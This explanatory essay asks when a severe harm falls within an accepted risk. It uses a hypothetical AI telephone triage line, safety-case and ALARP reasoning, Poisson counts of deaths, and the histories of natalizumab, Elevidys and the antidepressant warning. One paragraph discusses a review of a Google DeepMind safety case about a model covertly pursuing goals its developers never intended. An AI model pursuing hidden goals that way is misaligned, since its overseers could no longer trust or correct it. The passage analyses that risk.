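# When a severe AI harm falls within an accepted level of risk

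## What an accepted risk claims, and what an accident can disprove

Companies that sell drugs, vehicles or software that can kill people rarely promise that nobody will die. They argue that the remaining risk is small enough to accept, and a regulator or customer agrees. When someone then dies, somebody has to decide whether accepting that risk was a mistake.

In a hypothetical case, a health service uses an AI system to answer its telephone advice line and tell callers whether they need to go to hospital. Before launch, the developer wrote that the system would sometimes miss a heart attack, and that a caller would die as a result at most once in 10 million calls. The health service accepted this risk. After 4 million calls, a 58-year-old man rings about nausea and an aching jaw. The system tells him to rest and see a doctor in the morning, and he dies of a heart attack that night. Is his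 death a reason to think the system is less safe than the health service believed, or is it one of the deaths the health service had accepted?

The rate alone won't settle that, because the health service accepted a good deal more than a rate.

### What goes into an acceptance

The developer's document is a safety argument, which engineers usually call a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a near-identical definition from a British defence standard and dates the practice to 1965, when Britain's nuclear industry adopted it in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Under this approach, a regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show how it meets that goal. The paper also concedes that there is little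 robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating, and that industries adopted them mostly because the idea looks sound.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, here wrong advice to a caller who needs an ambulance. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards the developer plans. The IEC (2013), the international standards body for electrical technology, distinguishes in its vocabulary between the risk left after the designer's measures and the risk left after the user has added measures too. If the developer quoted a death rate for the software alone, and the health service then added nurses as a further safeguard, the deaths in the health service's records would reflect the second kind of risk, so it would be a mistake to compare them with the developer's rate.

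Residual risk becomes accepted when a named decision-maker judges it tolerable, for stated reasons, before the harm occurs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls this person the "risk owner", who either accepts the residual risk or spends more on reducing it. The timing matters because anyone can call a death tolerable afterwards.

The risk owner also needs an acceptance criterion, a rule for how much risk is too much. The simplest is a fixed limit. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses a limit of one runway overrun in a million taxi operations for an aircraft that steers itself on the ground. Investigators can compare a count of events with such a limit if they also know the exposure, meaning the amount of use over which the events occurred.

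British law uses a different test, "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In its guidance *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, takes the meaning from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may stop only where there is a "gross disproportion" between them. Under this test, a death can show that a risk should not have been accepted, even if the rate is exactly as promised. If the inquiry finds that one extra question about jaw pain would have caught the heart attack and added only five seconds to each call, the risk was never as low as reasonably practicable. The test also sets no upper limit on risk, so a product may be as safe as anyone can practicably make it and still kill too many people. For this reason, engineers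 tend to pair ALARP with an upper limit. Feakins and colleagues suggest ALARP for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), where even a negligible chance of catastrophe seems to make the risk infinite. It is hard to see how this helps, since no sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk.

The remaining kind of criterion requires the system to be no worse than a human, or than whatever it replaces. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, makes this kind of comparison between its crash rates and those of human drivers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a low-stakes example in which an AI model replaced one of two human reviewers of government tenders. Human pairs were inconsistent in 3.0% of cases and mixed pairs in 2.8%, against a tolerance of 5%. The trial had 200 synthetic tenders, so the difference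 amounts to less than one tender, which can support "not much worse" but hardly "better". Lee and colleagues also reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often rest on a baseline whose safety nobody has established. To make such a claim about the telephone line, the health service would need to know how often its nurses used to miss heart attacks, and it may well never have recorded this.

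### What a death can contradict

An acceptance bundles together several claims, and a death may contradict one of them while leaving the others alone. For the telephone line they are roughly these:

- The developer named the harm. If the system had talked a caller into a fatal overdose, the rate for missed heart attacks would be beside the point. Something similar happened in 2005 with natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug whose label now names the fatal infection that halted its sale.
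- The rate stays under the stated bound. People think of this claim first, and a single death often barely touches it.
- The cause is the one the developer assumed, say, callers with unusual symptoms. If the recording shows that the man also described crushing chest pain and a software fault dropped the sentence, then the developer estimated the rate of something else.
- The people at risk are the people the developer had in mind. An average of one death in 10 million calls is compatible with one in 100,000 among callers who speak little English, if they make up 1% of calls and nobody else dies.
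- The safeguards work as described. Perhaps a nurse should review every call that mentions jaw, arm or chest pain, and on that night nobody did.
- The benefit still outweighs the harm. The health service may have accepted some deaths because callers used to wait two hours for a nurse. If it has since hired enough nurses, the same death rate buys much less.

A single death can disprove some of these claims. One unlisted harm shows that the list was incomplete, and one unreviewed call disproves "a nurse reviews every such call". But a single death cannot disprove a claim about frequency. If the developer had claimed only that nurses catch 95% of dangerous calls, an occasional missed call would be expected.

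Severity is not on the list, which people outside the field tend to find hardest to accept. The man's death is as bad as his family thinks it is, but the developer wrote "death" in the document, so his dying rather than spending a week in hospital doesn't contradict it. Severity matters to the argument when it exceeds what the developer listed. If the document had mentioned only delayed treatment, for instance, his death would disprove the first claim, that the developer had named the harm.

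This works only if somebody has said how bad the listed harm can get. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that one of its models could not cause "severe harm" by covertly pursuing goals its developers never intended, but did not define severe harm. The reviewers had to supply their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Without a threshold in the safety case, only a catastrophe could clearly count against it.

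The health service should still investigate every such death, because nobody knows beforehand whether the cause, the caller and the safeguards were the assumed ones. Investigators can usually find out from a recording, a medical history and witnesses. The death may also be the first visible sign of what Denney and Pai call practical drift, in which operators relax one precaution after another to get more work done, nothing bad happens, and the system ends up running at a higher risk than anyone approved. What the investigation finds, and how many such deaths there have been, should determine whether the health service reopens the argument, that is, re-examines whether the claims and evidence still show acceptable safety.

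### What the count can show

At one death per 10 million calls, 4 million calls should bring 0.4 deaths on average. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when events are rare, independent and equally likely on every call. With an expected number λ, the chance of exactly *k* events is

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

If the developer's rate was exactly right (λ = 0.4), the health service still had a 33% chance of at least one death by now. It had a 6% chance of at least two deaths and a 0.8% chance of at least three.

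A count that is improbable under the accepted rate does not by itself show that the rate is wrong, because the count might be even less likely under other rates. We therefore compare the accepted rate with one ten times higher, which predicts four deaths in 4 million calls.

| Deaths in 4 million calls | Chance of at least this many at the accepted rate | Which rate does exactly this count favour? |
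|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | accepted rate, 37 to 1 |
| 1 | 33% | accepted rate, 3.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 6% | tenfold rate, 2.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.8% | tenfold rate, 27 to 1 |

The record still favours the developer's figure after the man's death because it also includes 4 million calls. Each death multiplies the odds on the higher rate by ten, and 4 million calls at these rates divide them by about 37. Just before the man rang, the record favoured the accepted rate by 37 to 1, and his death cut that to 3.7 to 1. His family is right that the death is evidence against the system, but it isn't enough to outweigh the rest of the record.

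How much evidence is enough depends on the odds one starts with. Someone who began at 9 to 1 in favour of the accepted rate over a tenfold rate would be at about 33 to 1 in favour after one death, and at 3 to 1 against after three. The result also depends on the alternative rate and the number of calls. One death in 4 million calls fits a rate two and a half times the accepted one slightly better than the accepted rate itself, by 1.4 to 1, and no inquiry could tell those two rates apart from the count alone. If the same man had died after only 100,000 calls, the chance of a death so early at the accepted rate would have been 1%, and the count would have favoured the tenfold rate by 9 to 1.

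To support the developer's figure of one death in 10 million calls with the usual 95% confidence, the health service would need about 30 million calls without a death. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that 95% confidence here means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. Four million calls without a death would rule out, at that confidence, only rates above about 7.5 in 10 million. One death would raise that limit to about 12 in 10 million, and the total needed to support the original figure to 47 million calls. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also conclude that each further failure calls for significantly more operation before anyone can support the claim. They use a more cautious method, which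 assumes the least favourable starting beliefs that an assessor's evidence allows. At 4 million calls, the developer's figure therefore rests mainly on testing and judgement from before launch, whether or not the man dies.

All of these calculations assume that calls are independent and the rate is constant. Three deaths in one weekend from the same faulty update are closer to one event than to three. Dependence can also make a system look safer than it is. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, model a system whose successes and failures may come in runs. Confidence in the system first grows with failure-free operation but falls after some point, because easy conditions can persist long enough to give an inadequate system a long record without failures.

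The calculations also assume that every death is counted, but a caller may die at home without anyone connecting the death to the phone call. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw number of incidents depends on how readily people report, how much they use the system, and how often a use does harm. They treat public incident databases as giving only a lower bound on harm. Suppose the health service in the invented case hears of half the deaths. Then the accepted rate predicts 0.2 recorded deaths and the tenfold rate predicts two, so a single recorded death now favours the tenfold rate by about 1.7 to 1, the reverse of the result when every death is counted. A record with no harm in it is no easier to interpret. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other AI systems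 that act physically, lists limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting and chance as explanations for such a record.

### Tying field data to particular claims

Deaths are too rare to be useful for monitoring a safety argument, but the failures that lead up to them are more common. Denney and Pai's 2024 paper shows how to use those failures, taking as its example an aircraft that keeps to the runway centreline with the help of a neural network that estimates its position from optical sensors. They lay out the causes that could push the aircraft off the line (a faulty controller, markings hidden by weather), the overrun that could follow, and the barriers in between, each with a probability of working. The safety argument then consists largely of claims about how rare each cause is and how reliable each barrier is. They attach an indicator to each claim, which specifies what to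 count, a limit, and the exposure over which to count it.

One barrier disengages the neural network when it goes wrong. In the example, this barrier failed in 8 of 32 flight tests, so it is initially estimated to work 75% of the time. Its indicator allows at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations. In service, the operator relaxes the barrier to free the runway sooner, and it fails 4 times in 10. Pooling tests and service gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%. The same four failures also raise the estimate of how often the markings are hidden, from 5% to 6.7%. Putting both changes through the diagram raises the estimated chance of an overrun from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, although no aircraft has left the runway. The official risk category stays at "low" throughout. If the operator also loosens the emergency braking, the estimate reaches 24 in 100,000, which exceeds the approved limit even if no accident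 has happened.

The numbers are illustrative and not fully consistent. The starting estimate is already above the target of one in a million, and the example assumes that the "low" category meets that target. The limit of 2 failures in 10 is also too sensitive, because a barrier that still worked 75% of the time would exceed it in nearly half of all runs of ten. These problems don't undermine the method. A health service that used it could count the calls that mentioned jaw pain and never reached a nurse. It would have hundreds of those calls before it had a second death, and it would know which claim they tested.

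The log has to be detailed enough for this. Salako and Muhammad describe a safety monitor in a car that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two of them needless interventions and two missed dangers. An assessor who knows only that there were four errors may be too optimistic even when trying to be careful. They also note that an error rate for one component does not give a rate of injuries per mile. Somebody has to link the two, as Denney and Pai's diagram does for the runway.

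By 2026 this way of thinking had reached the templates for AI safety arguments. Lee and colleagues offer one for systems that keep changing. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a given update, and the developer supports this partly by showing that indicators stay within bounds declared in advance. Field data can serve as evidence if it is recent, authentic and traceable to a particular version. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety argument similarly ask for a part that explains in words what observed behaviour would make the argument invalid. Practice is well behind, as at most 10% of the 112 studies that Lee and colleagues examined link claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions about what to do with the results.

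Their templates also cover the argument a developer is likely to make after a death. The developer explains what went wrong, tests rival explanations, and shows that a fix removes the cause. For the telephone line, this might be a good answer to the finding that a software fault dropped a sentence, but it does not show that deaths from other causes stay below one in 10 million. The fix also changes the system, and Salako and Muhammad warn that their results hold only between significant updates. Unless the developer can argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the old version's 4 million calls are not evidence that the new one is safe.

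## Natalizumab: a fatal infection that halted a drug in 2005 and became a labelled risk

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is a drug for multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. In February 2005 its manufacturer stopped selling it because one patient had died of a rare brain infection and a second had fallen ill with it. By early 2012 the same infection had killed 46 patients, and doctors were still prescribing the drug. Both decisions look right in hindsight. The regulator, the doctors and the patients had all agreed to the risk by 2012, but nobody had in 2005, and this explains the difference between the decisions far better than the number of deaths does.

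### The first cases

The drug is an antibody that keeps immune cells from crossing from the blood into the brain. This reduces the inflammation that drives multiple sclerosis, but it also leaves the brain more vulnerable to viruses. One of these is the JC virus, which has infected between 50% and 90% of adults without causing symptoms (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025, *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*). If the virus becomes active in the brain, it destroys the cells that insulate nerve fibres. The resulting disease, progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), usually leads to death or severe disability within weeks or months.

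*Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, by Jones and Katz, two officials in the neurology division of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, later gave the agency's account of what happened. The FDA approved natalizumab on 23 November 2004, after trials involving about 4,000 patients, none of whom had been diagnosed with PML. But only about 1,100 people with multiple sclerosis had taken the drug for a year or more, too few to be sure of finding a rare infection. If each had faced a risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would still have been one in three.

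On 18 February 2005, Biogen Idec, the manufacturer, gave the FDA preliminary information about two cases. Ten days later Biogen Idec and its partner Elan suspended sales, a step that Managed Healthcare Executive (2006) describes as voluntary. The FDA halted all clinical trials of the drug. According to its public advisory, *Suspended Marketing of Tysabri (natalizumab)*, both patients were in a long-term trial and had taken the drug for more than two years. They had also been taking interferon beta-1a, an older drug for the same disease. A third case soon came to light in a patient who had died after eight doses in a trial for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder.

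When sales stopped, nobody had shown that natalizumab caused PML. The FDA had searched its reports for PML in people taking a beta interferon and found no cases, which raised the suspicion that natalizumab, or the combination of the two drugs, was the cause. Jones and Katz write that the link was verified only as more data came in.

The companies did not need to wait for that, because the label did not list PML. The 2004 approval had therefore never covered it, and no rate existed to compare the cases with. Doctors can easily mistake PML for a relapse of multiple sclerosis, so there might have been two or twenty cases among the trial patients. The suspension gave the companies time to find out. It also left people with a disabling disease without an effective drug for some fifteen months, and some of them will have had relapses that natalizumab would have prevented.

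### The return in 2006

Biogen Idec reviewed every adverse event in its trial database and sought further data, such as brain scans, wherever PML was a possibility. It found no cases beyond the three already known. MedLink, a neurology reference, gives the resulting rate as about 1 in 1,000, based on more than 3,000 trial patients. With only three cases, the usual 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000, so the true risk could easily have been twice the published figure.

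In September 2005 the company applied to sell the drug again, with a plan to register and monitor patients. An FDA advisory committee voted unanimously in March 2006 to bring it back, because it worked well against relapses. Sales resumed that summer. The label now carried a boxed warning about PML, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. Patients were not to combine natalizumab with other multiple sclerosis drugs, and the label generally recommended it only for people who had tried an alternative without success or could not tolerate one.

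The FDA and the company also set up a restricted programme called TOUCH, which Jones and Katz describe. Every patient, prescriber and infusion centre must enrol. Before each monthly infusion, staff go through a checklist with the patient, and if any answer is positive, the infusion can't go ahead until the prescriber specifically authorises it. If the centre doesn't return the checklist, the company, with some allowances, sends no more of the drug for that patient. The prescriber must reauthorise the treatment every six months.

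Jones and Katz end their slides on TOUCH by asking "Does it really help?", an unusual question for a regulator to ask in public about its own safeguard. The question is fair because no known measure reliably prevents PML in people taking natalizumab. Stopping the drug early may help. According to the current label, patients whose PML was found on a scan before they had symptoms died less often, but nobody knows whether early detection saved them or their disease was milder to begin with. The clearer benefit of TOUCH is the data it provides. Because everyone has to enrol, the FDA knows how many Americans take natalizumab and for how long, which is more than it knows about most drugs.

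### Why later deaths did not stop sales again

All three original patients had taken other drugs that affect the immune system, so the combination might have caused their infections. In August 2008, the FDA's *Information for Healthcare Professionals* (2008) reported two new cases in people who had taken natalizumab alone, which showed that these patients were also at risk. The FDA had not promised that they were safe. Its wording, reproduced in Fierce Biotech's *FDA Updates the Information for Healthcare Professionals Sheet for Tysabri (natalizumab)*, described the risk as unknown but apparently lower without the other drugs.

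The cases kept coming, and the published estimates of the risk moved a long way in both directions.

| Date of estimate | Cases of PML | Patients treated | Cases per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 3 | over 3,000 | 1 |
| 2009 | not stated | not stated | 0.12 |
| April 2011 | 102 | 82,732 | 1.2 |
| February 2012 | 212 | 99,571 | 2.1 |
| June 2015 | 566 | about 143,000 | 4.0 |
| February 2024 | not stated | not stated | 3.4 |

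The low figure for 2009 came from Biogen Idec's head of drug safety, who, Practical Neurology reported, revised the risk down from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.2 in 10,000. The 2011 figures are from MDedge's *Algorithm May Help Cut PML Risk With Natalizumab*. The 2015 figures are from the review *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis*, which also notes that doctors miss or misclassify many cases, so the real total may be higher. Glenn and colleagues give the 2024 figure, which comes from Biogen.

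The exposure figures are the weak part of this table because they count a patient who stopped after one infusion the same as one who has had sixty. PML is much more likely after two years of treatment than before, so the rate per patient looks low while most patients are new and rises as they stay on the drug. In the summer of 2008, the FDA counted only about 3,300 people in the United States who had taken natalizumab for at least a year and a half. The company's 2009 estimate was therefore weak evidence about the risk in the fourth year of treatment. The same effect explains how the number of cases could double in under a year, between the 2011 and 2012 reports, while the number of patients grew by a fifth and the drug itself became no more dangerous.

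Still, by 2012 there had been 212 cases of the infection, about twice as many as a risk of 1 in 1,000 predicted, and chance could not explain a difference that large. The FDA left the drug on the market anyway.

Part of the answer is that the label already described deaths of this kind and severity. In 2005 a single case had disproved the implicit claim that the label named the serious harms. After 2006 the label named PML, so further cases could not disprove that claim, and only the rate and the benefit mattered. The committee also had every reason to know that the 2006 estimate was rough. A rate of 2.1 per 1,000 was still within its range of uncertainty, although the 2015 rate of 4.0 was above it.

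The FDA reconsidered the risk several times but kept the drug on the market. In April 2011 it changed the label to give new information about the size of the risk, according to its *Safety update on Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) associated with Tysabri (natalizumab)* (2011), and it added further risk factors as it learned of them. Jones and Katz write that the agency was watching the incidence closely and saw no need for regulatory action. Neither they nor the label gives a rate that would have changed the agency's mind. This is a real weakness in the FDA's acceptance of the risk, because without a limit set beforehand, it could respond to a doubling and then a near-quadrupling of the original estimate by editing the label, and outsiders could not tell when it would stop doing so.

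Natalizumab's benefit held up at first. Glenn and colleagues cite a comparison in which 39% of patients on natalizumab showed no sign of active disease after two years, against 22% on a rival drug, fingolimod. This part of the case for natalizumab has weakened more recently because of a newer drug, ocrelizumab, and not because of PML deaths. Ocrelizumab works about as well, and the risk of PML with drugs of its type is orders of magnitude lower. For a patient who could take either drug, a PML risk that was worth accepting in 2006 may no longer be.

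### One average and very different patients

Finding out who was getting PML was also a better option for the FDA than withdrawal. The main study, *Risk of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Bloomgren et al., 2012), combined Biogen Idec's safety reports and clinical studies with data from an independent Swedish registry. It estimated the risk based on whether patients had antibodies to the JC virus, whether they had previously taken immunosuppressants, and whether treatment had lasted up to two years or from two to four.

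The researchers had blood samples from 5,896 patients with multiple sclerosis, and samples taken before diagnosis from 54 of the 212 people with PML. All 54 had antibodies. In an estimate published the same year, the FDA assumed that about 55% of patients have them. At that rate, if antibodies made no difference to the risk of PML, the chance of finding them in all 54 would be about one in 100 trillion.

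For patients with antibodies and earlier immunosuppressant use who were in their third or fourth year of treatment, Bloomgren and colleagues estimated 11.1 cases of PML per 1,000. For patients without antibodies, they estimated 0.09 or fewer. The ratio is more than 120 to 1, but its exact size is unreliable. All 54 PML patients with samples tested positive, so the 0.09 figure was calculated by assuming that one of them had tested negative. The confidence interval goes down to 8.3 for the high-risk group and up to 0.48 for the group without antibodies, and those two values give a ratio of only about 17 to 1. According to MDedge, all of the researchers worked for the manufacturer. They also had samples from only a quarter of the people with PML, but a bias would have to be very unusual to produce 54 positive results out of 54.

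Applying these rates to 100,000 hypothetical patients in their third and fourth years of treatment shows the differences in risk that the average concealed. The FDA's *New risk factor for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) associated with Tysabri (natalizumab)* (2012) provides the rates for patients with antibodies and the assumption that 18% of patients have previously taken immunosuppressants. The calculation treats antibody status and previous immunosuppressant use as independent.

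| Group | Patients | Risk per 1,000 | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antibodies | 45,000 | 0.09 | 4 |
| Antibodies, no earlier immunosuppressant | 45,100 | 4 | 180 |
| Antibodies and an earlier immunosuppressant | 9,900 | 11 | 109 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 2.9 | 293 |

A tenth of the patients account for over a third of the cases. Suppose one of them, a woman with mild disease, dies in 2013 in her third year of treatment. Her own risk was about 1 in 90, but someone who compared only totals would find nothing wrong, because her death fits the average. A blood test that the FDA had cleared in January 2012 would have helped to show her higher risk, and her doctor could have offered her something else. Her death would be hard to defend under the British test from the previous section, which requires a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. The same death in 2008 would have been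 easier to defend, because no doctor could have known then that she belonged to the high-risk group.

The label now gives separate figures. In the version revised in March 2025, Biogen's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the estimated risk for patients without antibodies is 1 in 10,000. For those with antibodies it depends on the other two factors:

| Months of treatment | No earlier immunosuppressant, cases per 1,000 | Earlier immunosuppressant, cases per 1,000 |
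|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | under 1 | 1 |
| 25–48 | 2 | 6 |
| 49–72 | 4 | 7 |
| 73–96 | 2 | 6 |

The highest risk is now seventy times the lowest. These figures come from about 100,000 American patients, whereas the 2012 estimates drew on patients worldwide, so the fall from 11 to 6 in the third and fourth years of treatment doesn't prove that the drug has become safer. The lower figures in the last row might reflect who stays on the drug that long.

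Even these groups mix patients with different risks. Laboratories can measure a patient's antibody level as an index, and Glenn and colleagues estimate the risk at 1 in 5,882 for patients with antibodies but an index below 1.5, and 1 in 855 for those above it. After two to four years, the estimate for the second group rises to 1 in 113. The risk for somebody with a low positive index is much closer to that of a patient with no antibodies than to that of the average patient who has them. How finely to divide patients depends partly on how much data there is, and anyone who quotes a group's rate in a safety argument should explain why they didn't divide the group further.

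### What the prescriber and the patient add

The FDA can decide that a drug is worth selling, but it cannot weigh the risk for a particular woman, because it doesn't know her antibody level, how disabled she is, or which drugs have already failed her, as her neurologist does. When natalizumab returned in 2006, the label guided that judgment by recommending the drug only after an alternative had failed. The current label has dropped that recommendation for multiple sclerosis and leaves physicians to consider whether the expected benefit is enough to offset the risk of PML. So at least two parties are now responsible for accepting the risk, the FDA for the population and the neurologist for the patient.

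The patient is the third. Under TOUCH the prescriber must explain the benefits and risks and give her a written guide, and a signed enrolment form goes on file. Her agreement matters because she is both the person who might die and the person who stands to benefit. She may care more about staying out of a wheelchair than about a 1 in 250 chance of PML, and no regulator could settle that for her. A caller to the telephone advice line in the previous section has no comparable choice, since nobody tells him the risk or offers him a nurse instead.

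A patient who agreed to natalizumab in 2009 based on the company's PML risk figure of 1.2 in 10,000, but who had JC virus antibodies and had previously taken immunosuppressants, would have faced about ninety times that risk by her third and fourth years of treatment. If she then died of PML, her consent would be a poor reason to call the death accepted, even if nobody had lied to her. The trial patients of 2005 had not agreed to any risk of PML. Consent also does not excuse a doctor who never ordered the antibody test.

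Consent also becomes outdated when a patient's risk changes. According to the label, 3% to 8% of patients without antibodies, the safest group, develop them each year. At those rates, between a seventh and a third of patients who start in this group will develop antibodies within five years. Glenn and colleagues recommend testing about every six months and stopping the drug if the index rises above 1.5. A patient whose result has changed needs to decide again using the new risk figure.

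### When a listed reaction still counts as unexpected

A drug company has to sort incoming reports long before anyone works out a rate. Section 314.80 of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, sets a test for this with two independent parts.

The company first asks whether the event was serious, which depends on the outcome and not on whether anyone thinks the drug was responsible. Serious events are those that result in death, immediate danger of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, plus some that needed treatment to prevent one of these. The company then asks whether the event was unexpected, meaning that the current label does not list it. If the event was both serious and unexpected, the company must report it to the FDA within 15 calendar days, investigate it promptly, and send any new information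 within a further 15 days. Everything else, including a death from a listed reaction, can generally wait for the periodic report, due every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that.

Natalizumab is a biological product, so companies report its adverse events under a companion rule, section 600.80, which uses the same two tests. The first cases of PML in 2005 were both serious and unexpected. A death from PML in 2012 was just as serious but by then expected, so the 15-day rule did not apply.

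An event is "expected" here if the drug's label lists it, regardless of what the pharmacology might suggest. A pharmacologist in 2004 could well have predicted that a drug which keeps immune cells out of the brain would lead to infections there, but PML would still have been unexpected because the label didn't list it.

A listed reaction can also count as unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than the label describes. Under the regulation, hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue, is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis or raised liver enzymes. An inflammation of the brain's blood vessels is also unexpected if the label lists only strokes in general, because it is more specific. In some patients on natalizumab, the JC virus attacks cells in the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, with or without PML. The current label names this condition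 separately. If it listed only PML, the first case of the cerebellar disease alone would be unexpected and require a report within 15 days.

Without these two clauses, a company could protect itself by listing everything. A label that warned of "brain disorders" and "death" would make almost any tragedy expected. The FDA's *Adverse Reactions Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2006) also discourages this by advising companies to leave out events that they have no reason to connect with the drug. However, a single case can be enough to list a serious reaction of a type that drugs typically cause. That is sensible for doctors, who want to know early, but it also means that one report can exempt every later case of the same kind and severity from the 15-day rule.

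### Who notices a rising rate

Neither part of the test depends on how often a reaction occurs. If a fatal listed reaction became ten times as common, each death would still be serious and expected, so the 15-day rule would not apply to any of them.

American law used to require companies to review how often serious, expected reactions occurred, and to alert the FDA within 15 working days of finding a significant increase. The FDA revoked that duty in June 1997 because, in its experience, these reports had not helped it to identify safety problems in time.

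This is easy to believe, because counts of drug reports have the weakness that Mengesha and colleagues described for AI incidents. When reports double, perhaps after a newspaper has covered the drug, the company often cannot tell whether the risk has doubled. But this is a reason to collect better data on exposure, and the revocation did not provide any. European law has kept a duty of this kind for medical tests, which a later section describes.

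American regulators have kept part of the idea. *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), an international guideline published by the FDA, gives a clinically important increase in an expected, serious reaction as an example of something that may call for rapid communication. The guideline deals mainly with drugs still in development, for which FDA rules require sponsors to report such an increase. For drugs already on sale, the FDA relies on three other mechanisms to detect one. The periodic report must contain an analysis of the reports received, as well as a list of them. The FDA runs statistical searches on its own database for reactions reported unusually often with one drug. It can also use Sentinel, a system that draws on insurance claims and medical records, where the number of people taking a drug is known.

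Natalizumab has a better system in TOUCH, but even that has to be maintained. Sandoz now sells Tyruko, a near-copy of the drug, so the cases and the patients are divided between two manufacturers. In a July 2026 letter headed *Supplement Approval* (2026), the FDA approved a new timetable for Sandoz's safety assessments so that it could get accurate figures on PML for all natalizumab products together. If each company had reported on its own schedule, the FDA would have had trouble matching the cases to the right number of patients.

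### Elevidys: liver injury on the label, then deaths from liver failure

Elevidys, a gene therapy from Sarepta Therapeutics, was a hard test of the severity clause in 2025. It treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the muscles and mostly affects boys. A modified virus carries a shortened version of the missing gene into the patient's cells. The FDA first approved it in June 2023 for children aged four and five who could still walk, and a year later extended the approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could not walk. The label included a warning of "acute serious liver injury" and an instruction for doctors to monitor the liver.

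In March 2025 Sarepta announced that a teenager had died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys. More than 800 patients had received it by then. The company noted that the label already described liver injury, but acknowledged that fatal liver failure was more severe than anything previously reported for the treatment. In June it announced a second death from the same cause. Both patients had been unable to walk.

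Both deaths were unexpected under the reporting rule. Liver failure is more severe than liver injury, much as hepatic necrosis is more severe than hepatitis in the regulation's own example, and nobody had seen a case with Elevidys before the first death. "Serious" could be read to cover these deaths, since the reporting rule uses the word to include death, but that reading would defeat the purpose of the clause. The second death still counted as unexpected, even though everyone involved knew by then that it could happen, because the test refers to the current label, which had not yet changed. The 1995 guideline likewise requires rapid reports of further cases until the company amends the document.

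After the second death, Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who could not walk, and the FDA opened an investigation. In July the agency learned of a third death from liver failure, that of a man in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus. On 18 July it asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta at first refused to stop shipments for patients who could walk, but agreed three days later. Before the end of the month, the FDA recommended resuming shipments for those patients.

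In November 2025 the FDA approved a new label for Elevidys, with a boxed warning about acute liver failure and deaths from it. The FDA also removed patients who cannot walk from the approved use and required Sarepta to study liver injury in about 200 more patients. Much as with natalizumab, a harm outside the label was followed by a pause, and the treatment then returned with the harm on the label, this time within eight months. But the FDA removed Elevidys's approval for the group in which both deaths had occurred, whereas it had left the decision about natalizumab to the highest-risk patients and their doctors. A patient can stop natalizumab's monthly infusions if her antibody index rises, while Elevidys is a single dose that cannot be reversed, and parents usually have to consent on a child's behalf.

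Parents of a boy who can still walk now make that decision with liver failure listed in the boxed warning. If he died of it, his death would be an expected event, and under the general rule Sarepta could wait to report it until the next periodic report.

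## The antidepressant warning for young people: what acting on a small risk did

In October 2004 the FDA ordered the makers of all antidepressants to add a boxed warning that the drugs increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. The drugs stayed on sale, but over the next few years doctors diagnosed and treated fewer young people for depression. Researchers still disagree about whether this decline led to deaths.

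Suicidal behaviour is harder to trace to a drug than PML is. PML is so rare that two cases in one trial were enough for researchers to suspect natalizumab. Many depressed teenagers think about suicide whether or not they take medication, so when one who was taking an antidepressant dies by suicide, nobody can tell from that death alone whether the drug contributed to it or failed to prevent it. To find out, researchers have to compare similar groups of patients with and without the drug.

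### What the trials found

The public pressure began in Britain. In October 2002, about 4.5 million people watched a BBC documentary on the antidepressant paroxetine and its possible link to self-harm (Khan, Arora and Prasad, *A Tragic Unintended Consequence*, 2026). In May 2003, Britain's drug regulator told doctors not to give paroxetine to anyone under 18, and the FDA issued its own advisory a few days later. The FDA also asked manufacturers for the data from their trials in children, many of which they had never published.

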